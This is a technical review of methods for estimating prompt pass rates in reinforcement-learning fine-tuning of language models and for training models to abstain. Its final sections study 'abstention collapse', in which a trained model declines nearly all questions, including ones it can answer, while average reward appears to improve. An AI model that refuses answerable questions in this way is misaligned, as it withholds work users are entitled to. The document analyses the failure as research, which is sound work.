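*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses only one rollout per prompt at each training step. It can do this because the starting model has already answered every prompt 64 times, and the trainer caches each prompt's success rate.

The cached rates become outdated as the model improves. BASIS updates them by assuming that training has multiplied every prompt's odds of success by the same factor, which it fits to the batch's rewards at each step. In the Qwen3-4B runs, the factor settled near 12. A prompt that the starting model solved 10% of the time then has a predicted pass rate of 58%, and one it solved 50% of the time has a predicted pass rate of 92%.

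BASIS then takes a weighted average of the other prompts' rewards. If Vᵢ is the updated prediction for prompt i and rⱼ is the reward on another prompt j, the published weights simplify for correct-or-wrong rewards to

Vᵢ × [Σ rⱼ/(1 − Vⱼ)] / [Σ Vⱼ/(1 − Vⱼ)]

where both sums leave out prompt i. The ratio compares the rewards with their predictions, and it is nearly the same for every prompt. If the other prompts do 10% better than predicted, a prediction of 0.2 becomes 0.22 and one of 0.7 becomes 0.77. The estimate is unbiased if all the predictions are wrong by the same factor, and Gong and colleagues prove that their weights give the lowest error among unbiased weighted averages when the true values are known. The batch therefore corrects the overall level, while everything that distinguishes one prompt from another comes from the cache.

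Gong and colleagues took a partly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and estimated each prompt's true pass rate from 256 rollouts. With batches of 64 prompts, BASIS had 69% less squared error than the batch mean used by REINFORCE++. It also had less error than the group mean from eight fresh rollouts. The error of REINFORCE++ nearly doubled as the standard deviation of pass rates within a batch rose from 0.21 to 0.31, which is expected because the variance, s, roughly doubled. The error of BASIS hardly changed.

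These comparisons don't count the cached rollouts. Increasing the cache from 8 to 64 rollouts per prompt cut the error by 55% to 59%. If the same ratio held in the main comparison, the advantage over REINFORCE++ would fall from 69% to between 24% and 31% with a cache of 8.

The cache takes about 1.1 million rollouts for the 17,398 training prompts, while the training run uses 76,800. Generating the cache takes a few hours on the same four GPUs, compared with about eight hours for training. Gong and colleagues put the overhead at well below 5% of training time, but they assume that many experiments share the cache.

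After 150 steps, Qwen3-4B with BASIS averaged 47.3% on seven maths benchmarks. GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt reached 47.1% after 300 steps, and single-rollout REINFORCE++ reached 43.1%. With two other training objectives, BASIS finished 0.9 and 2.1 points behind the eight-rollout versions after half as many steps. BASIS's accurate baseline saves online training time, but the trained model doesn't always match the accuracy reached with larger groups.

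BASIS overestimates the success rate on prompts that don't improve with the rest. If the starting model solved a prompt 10% of the time and training hasn't helped, BASIS still estimates 0.58. The single new rollout can't correct this, because BASIS leaves a prompt's own reward out of its estimate. The error only adds noise on average when the estimate is used as a baseline, but if the model abstains below a threshold of 0.5, the error would make it answer a prompt it usually gets wrong.

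Cached rates of exactly 0 or 1 are also a problem because adjusting the odds cannot change them. BASIS gives prompts with these rates a baseline of zero, which is reasonable if the model never solves the prompt. But if the model always solves it, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 instead of roughly zero, which adds noise without teaching the model anything.

### A smaller model's pass rate

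Before training starts, the model may have no results on most prompts. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, prove that a shared prior cannot rank such prompts. They score each prompt by the expected probability that a group will contain both right and wrong answers. If every prompt starts with a uniform prior and the group size is eight, every score is 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. Any other shared prior also gives identical scores, so the trainer picks prompts by their order in the file. Pooled estimates have the same limitation, because without rollouts λ is 1 and every prompt gets the common target, so only information about the prompts themselves can separate them.

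ThinkPrior gets that information from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which answers each prompt 16 times. Its success rate becomes the mean of a beta prior worth four rollouts, and the trainer adds the larger model's results as they arrive. The score also accounts for uncertainty. A prompt with a known pass rate of 0.5 scores 0.99, but one whose pass rate of 0.5 is only estimated from the smaller model scores 0.89, because its true rate could be close to 0 or 1.

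Sha and colleagues used this to choose from 250 maths problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Over 16 runs per method, ThinkPrior cut saturated groups in the first ten steps by 55% compared with starting from a uniform prior. Final accuracy did not clearly differ. The advantage faded by about step 40, and over the full 60 steps ThinkPrior wasted slightly more responses on saturated groups, 968 against 885. With 1,200 problems and 200 steps, it wasted 17% fewer.

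Combined with DAPO, ThinkPrior reached the same accuracy with 10.6% fewer rollouts, saving about 875 per run. The smaller model first had to write 4,000 responses. If each response takes as much compute as a rollout, five runs on the same problems would save more compute than this preparation used. Fewer runs would be enough if the smaller model's responses take less compute.

The smaller model is good at separating very easy prompts from very hard ones but less good at ranking those in between. The rank correlation between its success rates and the larger model's was 0.62 across all 250 problems, but 0.38 among the 76 problems most likely to give mixed results. Using a larger helper model did not clearly help, since models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all produced about the same share of saturated groups early in training.

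The smaller model always solved or always failed 21 of those 76 useful problems, so their scores were wrongly near zero. Of the 19 problems in the whole set that the smaller model solved every time, the larger model solved 13 only some of the time. Size alone is therefore not enough to predict which model will solve a prompt more often, and a regression from one model's rates to the other's would be safer than treating them as equal. Rollouts can correct these errors, but only for prompts that the trainer selects. In one recorded run, at least 14 of the 21 problems had entered training by step 30. The others may have entered later or not at all.

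The length of a small model's reasoning takes less compute to obtain, but it is a weaker signal. Sha and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-0.6B and found that nearly all the information came from whether the model hit its length limit. When the model finished within the limit, length predicted success no better than chance.

### The model's own internal states

The model being trained also contains information about how hard a prompt is. Choi and colleagues extract it with a probe, a small linear regression on values the model already computes. The inputs are the model's internal states, averaged over the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, and its average uncertainty about the next token. Their method is POISE, described earlier, in which each of two rollouts supplies the other's baseline.

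The probe learns during training, and its target for each rollout is the reward of the other rollout to the same prompt. Each target is 0 or 1, but the average target is the pass rate, so with enough prompts the regression learns to predict the pass rate. A buffer of recent steps steadies the fit. Each baseline is computed before the probe trains on the current batch, so a rollout's own reward cannot affect its baseline.

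On maths problems with Qwen3-4B, the probe's predictions were closer to eight-rollout averages than those of a separately trained value model the same size as Qwen3-4B. This comparison somewhat favors the probe, which is given a response, while the value model is given only the prompt. Choi and colleagues also report competitive results for coding, tool use and instruction following, with models of up to 120 billion parameters.

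An accurate prediction saves rollouts that a trainer can spend on other prompts. Choi and colleagues show that with B rollouts in total and m per prompt, the variance of the policy gradient is

(W + mA)/B

where W is the variance within prompts and A is the variance between them. For a given baseline, fewer rollouts per prompt means less noise, because the batch then covers more prompts. GRPO cannot take full advantage of this, since it needs several rollouts to estimate its baseline. In training on six kinds of task, POISE outperformed DAPO with eight rollouts per prompt and had lower gradient variance.

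The probe takes almost no compute to run and adapts as the model changes. It can distinguish prompts with the same topic and cached success rate if the model's states differ. It is likely to misjudge prompts that the model answers confidently but wrongly, because the states may then resemble those for easy prompts. Such a mistake only adds noise when the prediction serves as a baseline, but it would produce a wrong label if the prediction were used to set training labels.

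POISE is close to the regression half of the Fay–Herriot model because it predicts each prompt's pass rate but gives no direct weight to the prompt's own results. These would be simple to add. If the probe's squared error is 0.03 and a single reward has a variance of 0.1375, the best baseline for one rollout would put a weight of 0.82 on the probe and 0.18 on the other rollout's reward, cutting the squared error by about 18%. The gain would be smaller if the internal states already indicate whether that other rollout was correct. With more rollouts, the prompt's own results would get more weight and could outweigh a confident but wrong prediction.

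## Reusing a prompt's earlier rollouts

A prompt's earlier results describe that exact prompt, whereas topic averages and other models' predictions describe what it has in common with other prompts. But the earlier results come from an older version of the model. Old failures make the estimated pass rate too low if the model has since improved on the prompt, and old successes make it too high if the model has forgotten how to solve it.

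If the model never learns to solve a prompt, however, the prompt's old results stay accurate. A prompt with a steady pass rate of 0.1 keeps an estimate near 0.1, even if the rest of the batch becomes easy. The model should usually decline such prompts, so their history is a safer pooling target than the batch mean. Past rollouts are also independent of the new response, so they are valid for a baseline.

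### Sampling noise and drift

A simple way to favor recent results is to shrink the old counts before adding new ones. With a discount ρ between 0 and 1, a group with k successes in G rollouts changes the counts to

successes = ρ × old successes + k

failures = ρ × old failures + (G − k)

The estimate is successes divided by total rollouts, which is the beta-binomial formula with the discounted history as its prior. Suppose a prompt has 12 old successes and 4 old failures, and the newest group has 2 successes in 8 rollouts. With ρ = 0.5, the old counts become 6 and 2. Adding the newest group gives 8 successes and 8 failures, so the estimate is 0.50, and λ, the weight on the history, is one half. Without a discount, λ would be two thirds and the estimate 0.58. The newest group alone gives 0.25.

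The best discount depends on how far the pass rate moves between visits. Take a prompt with six visits of eight rollouts each, whose pass rate climbs steadily to 0.5 at the latest visit. The typical (root-mean-square) errors are:

| Discount ρ | Pass rate rises 0.01 per visit | Pass rate rises 0.05 per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (latest group only) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 (all results count equally) | 0.08 | 0.14 |

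Weighting all of a prompt's rollouts equally works best when its pass rate drifts slowly. When the drift is fast, this undiscounted estimate lags the true pass rate by 0.125 on average, and a discount of 0.5 does better. The undiscounted estimate is still more accurate than one based on the latest group alone.

### A memory that depends on how much the model has changed

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO), sample only one rollout per prompt at each step and take the baseline entirely from the prompt's history. Their tracker works as follows:

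1. Before training, sample eight rollouts per prompt and store the success rate as if it came from eight counts.
2. When the prompt comes up, sample one rollout and subtract the stored estimate from its reward.
3. Measure how far the model has moved since the prompt's last visit, using the KL divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. Discount the old counts by ρ = 2^(−D/H), where H is a constant that sets the speed of forgetting, then add the new result.

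Xu and Ding keep ρ between 0.875 and 0.96, which gives the tracker a memory of about 8 to 25 rollouts. They then normalize the advantages over the whole batch.

The discount doesn't change the baseline for the current rollout, because it multiplies successes and failures by the same factor and their ratio stays the same until a new result arrives. If a prompt returns after a long gap, its baseline is still the old estimate, however much the model has changed. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 but the true pass rate has risen to 0.8. The estimate then takes six visits on average to pass 0.5 with a memory of 8 rollouts, and 17 with a memory of 25.

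On five maths competition benchmarks, Qwen3-8B with access to a Python interpreter had these average scores:

| Method | Majority vote of 32 answers | Average single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 48.1 |
| GRPO | 60.4 | 55.7 |
| SPO | 63.8 | 56.0 |

SPO's gain over GRPO is 3.4 points in majority voting but only 0.3 points in single-answer accuracy. The methods also differed in more than the baseline. Both used 2,048 rollouts per step, but SPO spread them over 2,048 prompts and GRPO over 256, and SPO favored prompts of medium difficulty. Xu and Ding isolated the tracker's effect better in a smaller test. When they removed the tracker and only normalized rewards over the batch, which amounts to using the batch mean as the baseline, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell substantially.

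### Discounted counts for choosing prompts

*Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS), which uses discounted counts to select prompts before generating any responses. MoPPS starts each prompt with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. At each step, it draws a random pass rate from every candidate's beta distribution and trains on the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5. Because the draws are random, a prompt with an uncertain pass rate can be selected even when its average estimate is far from 0.5.

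After the rollouts, MoPPS updates the successes to

ρ × old successes + (1 − ρ) × 1 + k

and updates the failures in the same way. The middle term restores the part of the prior that the discount removed. With ρ = 0.5 and eight rollouts per visit, the total count settles at 18, so the newest group has 44% of the weight. With ρ = 1, the total keeps growing, and by the tenth visit the newest group has only 10%.

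Qu and colleagues used ρ = 1 for maths problems, where they judged pass rates changed slowly, and ρ = 0.5 for the Countdown number game and geometry. On Countdown, ρ = 0.5 gave better training results than keeping all the history or only the latest group.

The paper also proves an error bound. If the pass rate moves by at most δ between steps, the new error is below

ρ × (previous error + δ) + (1 − ρ)/2 + η

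with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Gη²), where η is an allowance for sampling noise. This guarantee is too weak to be useful. Applying it repeatedly with any ρ below 1 gives a limit above 0.5, while guessing 0.5 for every prompt can never be wrong by more than 0.5. With eight rollouts, 95% confidence requires η = 0.48, so at ρ = 0.5 the bound is at least 0.73 after a single step. It is so loose because the proof gives the new group's noise its full weight, although the estimate averages that group with older ones.

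The experiments are better evidence. The rank correlation between predicted and observed success rates rose during training and settled above 0.5. MoPPS also nearly matched dynamic sampling, which generates responses for extra prompts and discards those with saturated groups:

| Task and model | Uniform selection | Dynamic sampling | MoPPS | Rollouts: dynamic sampling / MoPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
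| Maths, 1.5B | 48.6 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 2,933,000 / 737,000 |
| Maths, 7B | 59.3 | 62.4 | 62.2 | 1,147,000 / 287,000 |
| Countdown, 3B | 69.9 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 1,141,000 / 246,000 |

MoPPS therefore used 21% to 25% as many rollouts, but it updates a prompt's counts only when it selects that prompt. A prompt with an early run of failures gets few new rollouts, so its estimated success rate can stay low after the model has learned to solve it.

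### Weighting past rewards by age

*Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (KAE; Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes a weighted average of a prompt's past rewards and the rewards in its current group, leaving out the reward of the rollout being scored, as in RLOO. The weights come from a kernel, a function that decreases with a reward's age. In the main experiments, the weights fall linearly and reach zero after about four earlier steps. For example, rewards from zero to four steps ago could have weights of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

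The bandwidth h sets how far back the kernel reaches, as a share of training so far. A wider kernel averages more rewards but includes older ones. Gong and colleagues prove that the bias grows in proportion to h, while the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/(Nh), where N is the number of rewards available for the prompt. Squared bias and variance balance when h is proportional to N^(−1/3), and the squared error then falls as N^(−2/3). Eight times as many rewards therefore cut the squared error by a factor of four, whereas they would cut it by a factor of eight if the model did not change. The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks as training continues, so that the model drifts more slowly.

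The team measured the error at three points in training on two maths datasets. KAE's squared error in the pass rate was 64% to 73% below GRPO's and more than 92% below that of the batch mean. Its gradient error was only 5% to 9% below GRPO's. This roughly matches the earlier calculation, in which removing 70% of the baseline error with eight rollouts cuts the gradient noise by about 9%.

These results depend on KAE's unusual schedule, which trains on the same minibatch for 8 to 10 consecutive steps, so the past rewards come from almost the same model. In ordinary training, a prompt returns only after a pass through the dataset. With 7,500 problems and 256 per step, that takes about 29 steps, while the kernel covers only four.

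KAE improved final accuracy modestly over GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.5% on six benchmarks after training on the MATH dataset with KAE and 40.1% with GRPO. After training on a larger dataset, the averages were 44.5% and 42.9%. GRPO still scored lower after training on MATH when given the same schedule, which suggests that the history helped. With one rollout per prompt, accuracy fell late in training without a baseline but not with KAE. Gong and colleagues repeated this test five times on grade-school problems.

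### Reweighting stored responses

Discounts and kernels treat every result of the same age alike. *DARE* instead weights each old response by how likely the current model is to write it. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, store a prompt's recent responses with their rewards and their probabilities under the model that produced them. Each response gets the weight

w = current probability / old probability

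and the estimated pass rate is the weighted share of correct responses. This is importance sampling, with the weights rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose two of eight stored responses are correct. If the current model is three times as likely to write each correct response and half as likely to write each wrong one, the estimate is 6/(6 + 3) = 0.67 instead of 0.25. The trainer has to run the current model over the stored text, but this takes much less time than generating new responses.

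Each weight is the product of the probability ratios for every token in a response, so it can become extreme. DARE caps the logarithm of this product at 4 in either direction, which keeps the weights between 0.018 and 55. For a response of 3,072 tokens, the longest that DARE allows in training, the weight reaches the cap if the log-probability of each token changes by an average of only 0.0013. Beyond that point, the weights no longer fully correct for drift.

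Zhou and colleagues compared estimators by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and checking each prediction against a fresh group of eight rollouts. DARE had the smallest error, close to the 0.17 difference between two fresh groups. The alternatives included MoPPS's counts, the prompt's previous failure rate, a prediction from similar prompts, the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, and the model's own judgment of difficulty. All of them had average absolute errors above 0.25, which grew after about 40 steps.

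A good estimator could bring the difference below 0.17, because that figure includes the noise of both groups. A perfect estimate of the pass rate would differ from one group's measured rate by only about 0.12.

Better estimates did not clearly improve the final model. Zhou and colleagues compared the estimators by using each one only to select prompts near a pass rate of 0.5. Accuracy on 500 maths problems was 69.8% with DARE's estimator, 69.7% with MoPPS's counts and 69.8% with the model's own judgment, compared with 67.4% for random selection. DARE's larger gains came from its full method, which also includes hints, extra rollouts for hard prompts and rewards that depend on length.

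Reweighting cannot help when every stored response failed, because the weighted share of correct responses is zero whatever the weights. DARE's formula for choosing prompts then gives the prompt a selection probability of exactly zero, so it gets no new rollouts that could correct the estimate. At the published settings, even a prompt with an estimated pass rate of 0.25 gets less than a millionth of the selection weight of one at 0.5, although the paper describes the rule as keeping hard prompts in training.

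### When the trainer keeps only mixed groups

A history can also be wrong because of which results the trainer records. As noted earlier, keeping only mixed groups makes hard prompts look easier than they are and easy prompts look harder. For correct-or-wrong rewards, the expected success rate among these groups is

p(1 − p^(G−1)) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

For p = 0.1 and G = 4, this is 0.0999/0.3438, or about 0.29. Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit in these groups. A correct answer would have an advantage of 0.9 if the baseline were the true pass rate, but it has an advantage of 0.75 in a group with one success.

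In ordinary GRPO without division by the standard deviation, this bias does no harm because the average update also includes the saturated groups, whose advantages are zero. With four rollouts, a prompt with p = 0.1 produces a mixed group 34% of the time, and the average update from a mixed group is 8.7 × ∇p. A prompt with p = 0.5 produces one 87.5% of the time, with an average update of 3.4 × ∇p. Multiplying frequency by average update gives 3 × ∇p for both prompts, so they have equal weight in the objective. If the trainer instead redraws each prompt's group until it is mixed, the harder prompt gets about 2.5 times as much weight as the easier one.

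To correct the bias, Yang and colleagues use the weighting described earlier, called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). After each batch, it updates its running estimate of the model's overall accuracy, C:

new C = (1 − σ) × old C + σ × batch accuracy

Here σ is the standard deviation of C over recent batches, so C adjusts faster when accuracy is changing. If a prompt's group mean is below C, HA-DW multiplies the advantages of correct answers by e^gap and those of wrong answers by e^(−gap), where gap is the absolute difference between the group mean and C. If the group mean is above C, it does the reverse. With a group mean of 0.25 and C = 0.6, the advantages change from +0.75 and −0.25 to about +1.06 and −0.18, before all advantages are scaled by the same constant.

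HA-DW does not learn from a prompt's own earlier rollouts. It raised GRPO's average on five maths benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% with Qwen3-4B-Base. But replacing C with a fixed value of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave 47.8% to 48.1%, so at least half of the gain did not depend on history. Since saturated groups already balance the update, HA-DW more likely helps by giving hard prompts more weight.

The bias matters when the trainer uses the success rate itself, for example in a history, a label or an abstention decision. If the tracker records only mixed groups of four, a prompt with p = 0.9 has an average observed rate of 0.71. At an abstention threshold of 0.75, the model would learn to decline a prompt it answers correctly 90% of the time. A longer history reduces the variance of the estimate but not its bias. The tracker should therefore record every group, including those the policy update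 ignores.

Keeping only the fastest responses can cause a similar bias. In a simulation, Xu and Ding started 48 responses and kept the first 24 to finish, which took 112 seconds, compared with 486 for complete groups. If slow responses fail more often, the recorded success rates will be too high.

### When earlier results decide what to sample next

Even a complete record can give biased estimates if the results determined how many rollouts the trainer drew. Suppose many prompts have a pass rate of 0.3 and the trainer gives each one four rollouts. It then drops the prompts with no successes and gives the rest 12 more. The dropped prompts keep their estimate of zero, while the extra rollouts correct estimates that were too high. As a result, the average observed rate across all the prompts is 0.25 instead of 0.30.

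Stopping early can push the average the other way. If the trainer samples a prompt until it has both a right and a wrong answer, the expected number of rollouts is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.1. At p = 0.1, the observed success rate averages 0.21, about twice the true value. V0.5 samples more when a group's results conflict with its prediction, so the amount of data it collects also depends on the results.

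Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, show that shrinkage can still work with such data. They study many experiments that stop at times chosen from their own results, such as online tests of changes to a shopping website. The same argument applies to rollouts. If a prompt has k successes in N rollouts, the probability of its full record is

p^k (1 − p)^(N−k) × (a factor for the trainer's decisions)

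The second factor depends on the results but not directly on p, because the trainer has no access to p, so this factor cancels in Bayes' rule. For a given prior mean m and strength κ, the estimate is still (k + κm)/(N + κ), whatever rule the trainer used to decide when to stop.

The factor also cancels when a trainer fits the prior by maximum likelihood. Adusumilli and colleagues prove that this fit remains valid for adaptive data, even though it treats the sample sizes as fixed in advance. Methods that work backward from the distribution of observed averages can give biased results on such data. The James–Stein formula and the method of moments also rely on the spread of those averages, so a trainer with adaptive histories should fit m and κ by maximum likelihood.

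Letting the prior depend on the number of rollouts is another mistake. A prompt may have many rollouts because its early results averaged near 0.5. Using the number of rollouts as further evidence then counts those results twice, and Adusumilli and colleagues show that the resulting estimates shrink too little.

Their theorems assume normally distributed outcomes and true values that stay fixed, so they don't cover a model that changes during training. The argument also holds only if the record is complete. If the trainer discards saturated groups, the probability of each remaining group has an extra factor of 1/(1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G), which doesn't cancel because it depends on p.

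### Limiting the age of an estimate

A prompt that the trainer rarely selects can keep a wrong estimate for the rest of training. SPO reduces this risk by choosing prompts in proportion to √(q(1 − q)) + 0.05, where q is the estimated pass rate. A prompt with an estimate of zero still comes up one eleventh as often as one with an estimate of 0.5.

Discounting the counts at every step, even when the prompt isn't sampled, would keep old evidence from counting as much as new evidence, but it would also move the estimate back toward the prior mean, which is a problem for abstention. Suppose the model has failed a prompt eight times out of eight, the prior mean is 0.6 and the prior strength is 2. The estimate is 0.12. With a discount of 0.98 per step and no new rollouts, it rises to 0.39 after 100 steps and 0.56 after 200. At a threshold of 0.5, the estimate would then favor answering a prompt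 that the model has never solved. Training should therefore collect new rollouts for a prompt before an old estimate changes a decision.

A practical rule is to set a maximum age and resample every prompt that reaches it:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error from drift and divide it by the typical change in pass rate per step. If the limit is 0.1 and pass rates move by 0.001 per step, the maximum age is 100 steps.
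2. Divide the number of rarely selected prompts by the maximum age. With 3,000 such prompts, the trainer needs to reserve 30 places per step, or 12% of a batch of 256.
3. Fill those places with the prompts that have waited longest. Random selection is less reliable: with a 1% chance per step, 37% of prompts would still be waiting after 100 steps.
4. Record all the results, including saturated groups. If they disagree sharply with the history, sample another group and drop the old counts if the disagreement persists.

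The trainer should draw a new group of rollouts for a training label or an abstention decision near the threshold, even if the estimate has not reached the maximum age.

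## Estimating the value of abstaining

A trainer can estimate a prompt's pass rate only from rollouts in which the model attempts an answer. Once abstaining earns its own reward, the number of attempts depends on the model's policy. Eight rollouts may contain anywhere from zero to eight attempts, so the trainer has the least evidence about the prompts on which the model abstains most.

### Fixed rewards for abstaining

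Most methods that train abstention don't estimate anything per prompt. *TruthRL* (2025) trains with GRPO and the basic scheme with a penalty of 1, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. An abstention therefore always has a larger advantage than a mistake in the same group, and the threshold for answering is a 0.5 probability of being correct.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared the two rewards on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave these results, in percent:

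| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | +12.6 |
| TruthRL reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | +23.4 |

The last column gives the average score under TruthRL's reward, in points per 100 questions. The model trained with TruthRL's reward scores highest, but it answers 21 fewer questions per 100 correctly than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

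Mohamadi and colleagues vary the penalty c and call their version Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles with penalties from 0 to 20. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones. On difficult maths problems with Qwen3.5-4B, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, and the model still answered 87.6% of the problems correctly.

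Larger penalties made training less stable. With c = 10, the puzzle model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but this rate fell to 10% by step 300. With c = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

Jha and colleagues fixed the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. On multiple-choice medical questions, two small models abstained at these rates:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
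|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's abstention rate jumps when the threshold passes its average accuracy. Even the highest threshold is below Qwen's average accuracy, and Qwen keeps answering most questions.

### How training collapses into abstaining

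The jump fits a condition that *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) gives for abstention collapse, in which a model learns to decline nearly everything, including questions it can answer. Collapse can occur when the average pass rate is below the threshold, so that answering every question would lose reward on average. It also requires abstaining to be a separate action and the same parameters to control the decision on every prompt.

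To see the mechanism, let s be the probability of answering a prompt and v its logit. The total push on v is

s(1 − s) × [expected reward of answering − β(v − v₀)]

The β term comes from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose logit was v₀, and is meant to pull the model back if it drifts. Because s(1 − s) multiplies both terms, the pull back toward answering disappears along with the reward signal as the model stops answering.

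If every prompt had its own logit, this would do little harm, because the decision for each prompt would converge to nearly the right one, as Che and colleagues prove. In a real model, prompts share parameters, so training on hard prompts also lowers the probability of answering easy ones. The shared parameters in effect pool the decision across prompts, even if the trainer's estimates are not pooled.

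Che and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. They tracked 500 held-out questions that the model could answer. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, the team removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and began to recover only after about 6,000 more steps.

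A trainer who looks only at the average reward could easily mistake the collapse for steady improvement, because the average rises toward zero as the model stops making penalized mistakes.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes another problem once answers become rare. If a group of eight contains one answer and seven abstentions, that answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Even with c = 3, which sets a threshold of 0.75, these groups train the model toward a threshold of 0.5. Discarding groups in which every rollout abstains doesn't prevent the collapse, because the trainer uses more rollouts per step and the average push per rollout stays the same.

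TruthRL's penalty is already 1, so this distortion doesn't affect it. Che and colleagues also suggest that TruthRL's training data may not meet the condition on average accuracy. Gao and colleagues, however, found that in their setup the same reward often led the model to abstain on every question. They trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining has a positive advantage in every such group, and these groups are common early in training, before the model has learned to answer more questions correctly.

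### When no rollout abstains

The opposite problem occurs when the model almost never abstains. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) scores a correct answer 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0, where t is the threshold stated in the prompt. If no rollout in a group abstains, every reward includes −t, and subtracting the mean removes it. With one correct answer out of four, the leave-one-out advantages are +1 for the correct answer and −0.33 for each wrong one, whether t is 0.65 or 0.85.

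Under rewards of +1 and −c, the penalty changes the size of the advantages in a group with no abstentions, but dividing by the standard deviation removes this effect. Either way, the model can learn when to abstain only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. The average update is still correct, but it comes from a small share of the groups. A model that abstains 1% of the time produces at least one abstention in only 8% of groups of eight.

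Jha and colleagues saw an extreme case on open-ended maths problems. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of them, so about one group in 400 would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning alone, the abstention rate was zero. When they first trained the model on data with 30% of the labels replaced by "I don't know", it abstained on 39% of the problems after reinforcement learning, although only 35% of its responses were correct.

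Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in four ways, with three random seeds each. Using eight rollouts instead of four to compute the baseline raised the average score by 0.008. Training on each question at several thresholds added 0.010, and making the reward depend on the stated threshold added 0.036. All three 99% confidence intervals include zero, and each effect was negative for at least one seed. The centering problem may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

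A separate model trained to judge whether an answer is correct did better than a filter based on the original model's confidence. With Qwen3-14B left unchanged, switching from the filter to this selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, even the selector scored below always abstaining.

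### TIAR: adjusting the advantage for each prompt

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, put a per-prompt estimate directly into the abstention advantage. Their method, Trajectory-Informed Advantage Reweighting, starts with TruthRL's rewards and then works as follows:

1. Compute ordinary GRPO advantages for the whole group.
2. Estimate the pass rate, p, as the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts, ignoring abstentions.
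3. Add 1 − 2p to the advantage of every rollout that abstained. If there were no attempts, add nothing.

The formula is the abstention value for a penalty of 1. The adjustment is +1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds.

TruthRL's reward already favors abstaining by this amount. When the estimate is accurate, TIAR therefore leaves the threshold at 0.5 and strengthens the push on prompts far from that threshold. TIAR doubles the push before division by the standard deviation.

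Pan and colleagues first tried using 1 − 2p as the reward for abstaining. This changes the group's mean and standard deviation, and so changes the advantages of right and wrong answers too. Adding the adjustment after normalization avoids this. For a group with one correct answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, p is 0.25 and the adjustment is +0.5:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstaining |
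|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.38 |
| 1 − 2p as the reward | +1.26 | −1.26 | +0.63 |
| TIAR | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.88 |

The change in the mean mostly cancels, as with any baseline. But the standard deviation rises from 0.66 to 0.79, which shrinks the gap between a right and a wrong answer from 3.02 to 2.53. In a single run, using 1 − 2p as the reward lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points compared with TruthRL and raised the abstention score by 0.15.

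That score is F1, which is high only if the model declines most unanswerable questions and answers most of the others. Pan and colleagues measured it on AbstentionBench, which has 31 sets of questions, many with false premises or missing information. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 factual questions, with groups of eight, using one random seed.

TIAR did not clearly improve on TruthRL. With Llama, it had a higher F1 on 17 of the 31 sets, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good 36% of the time. Its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for TruthRL. The abstract reports the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the main results TIAR has the sole highest score in one category with Llama and two with Qwen.

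Pan and colleagues also varied the weight on the adjustment. On one set of questions, accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% with a weight of 0.3 and 56% with a weight of 0.5. They conclude that a small weight destabilizes training, but random variation between single runs is at least as likely to explain the drop.

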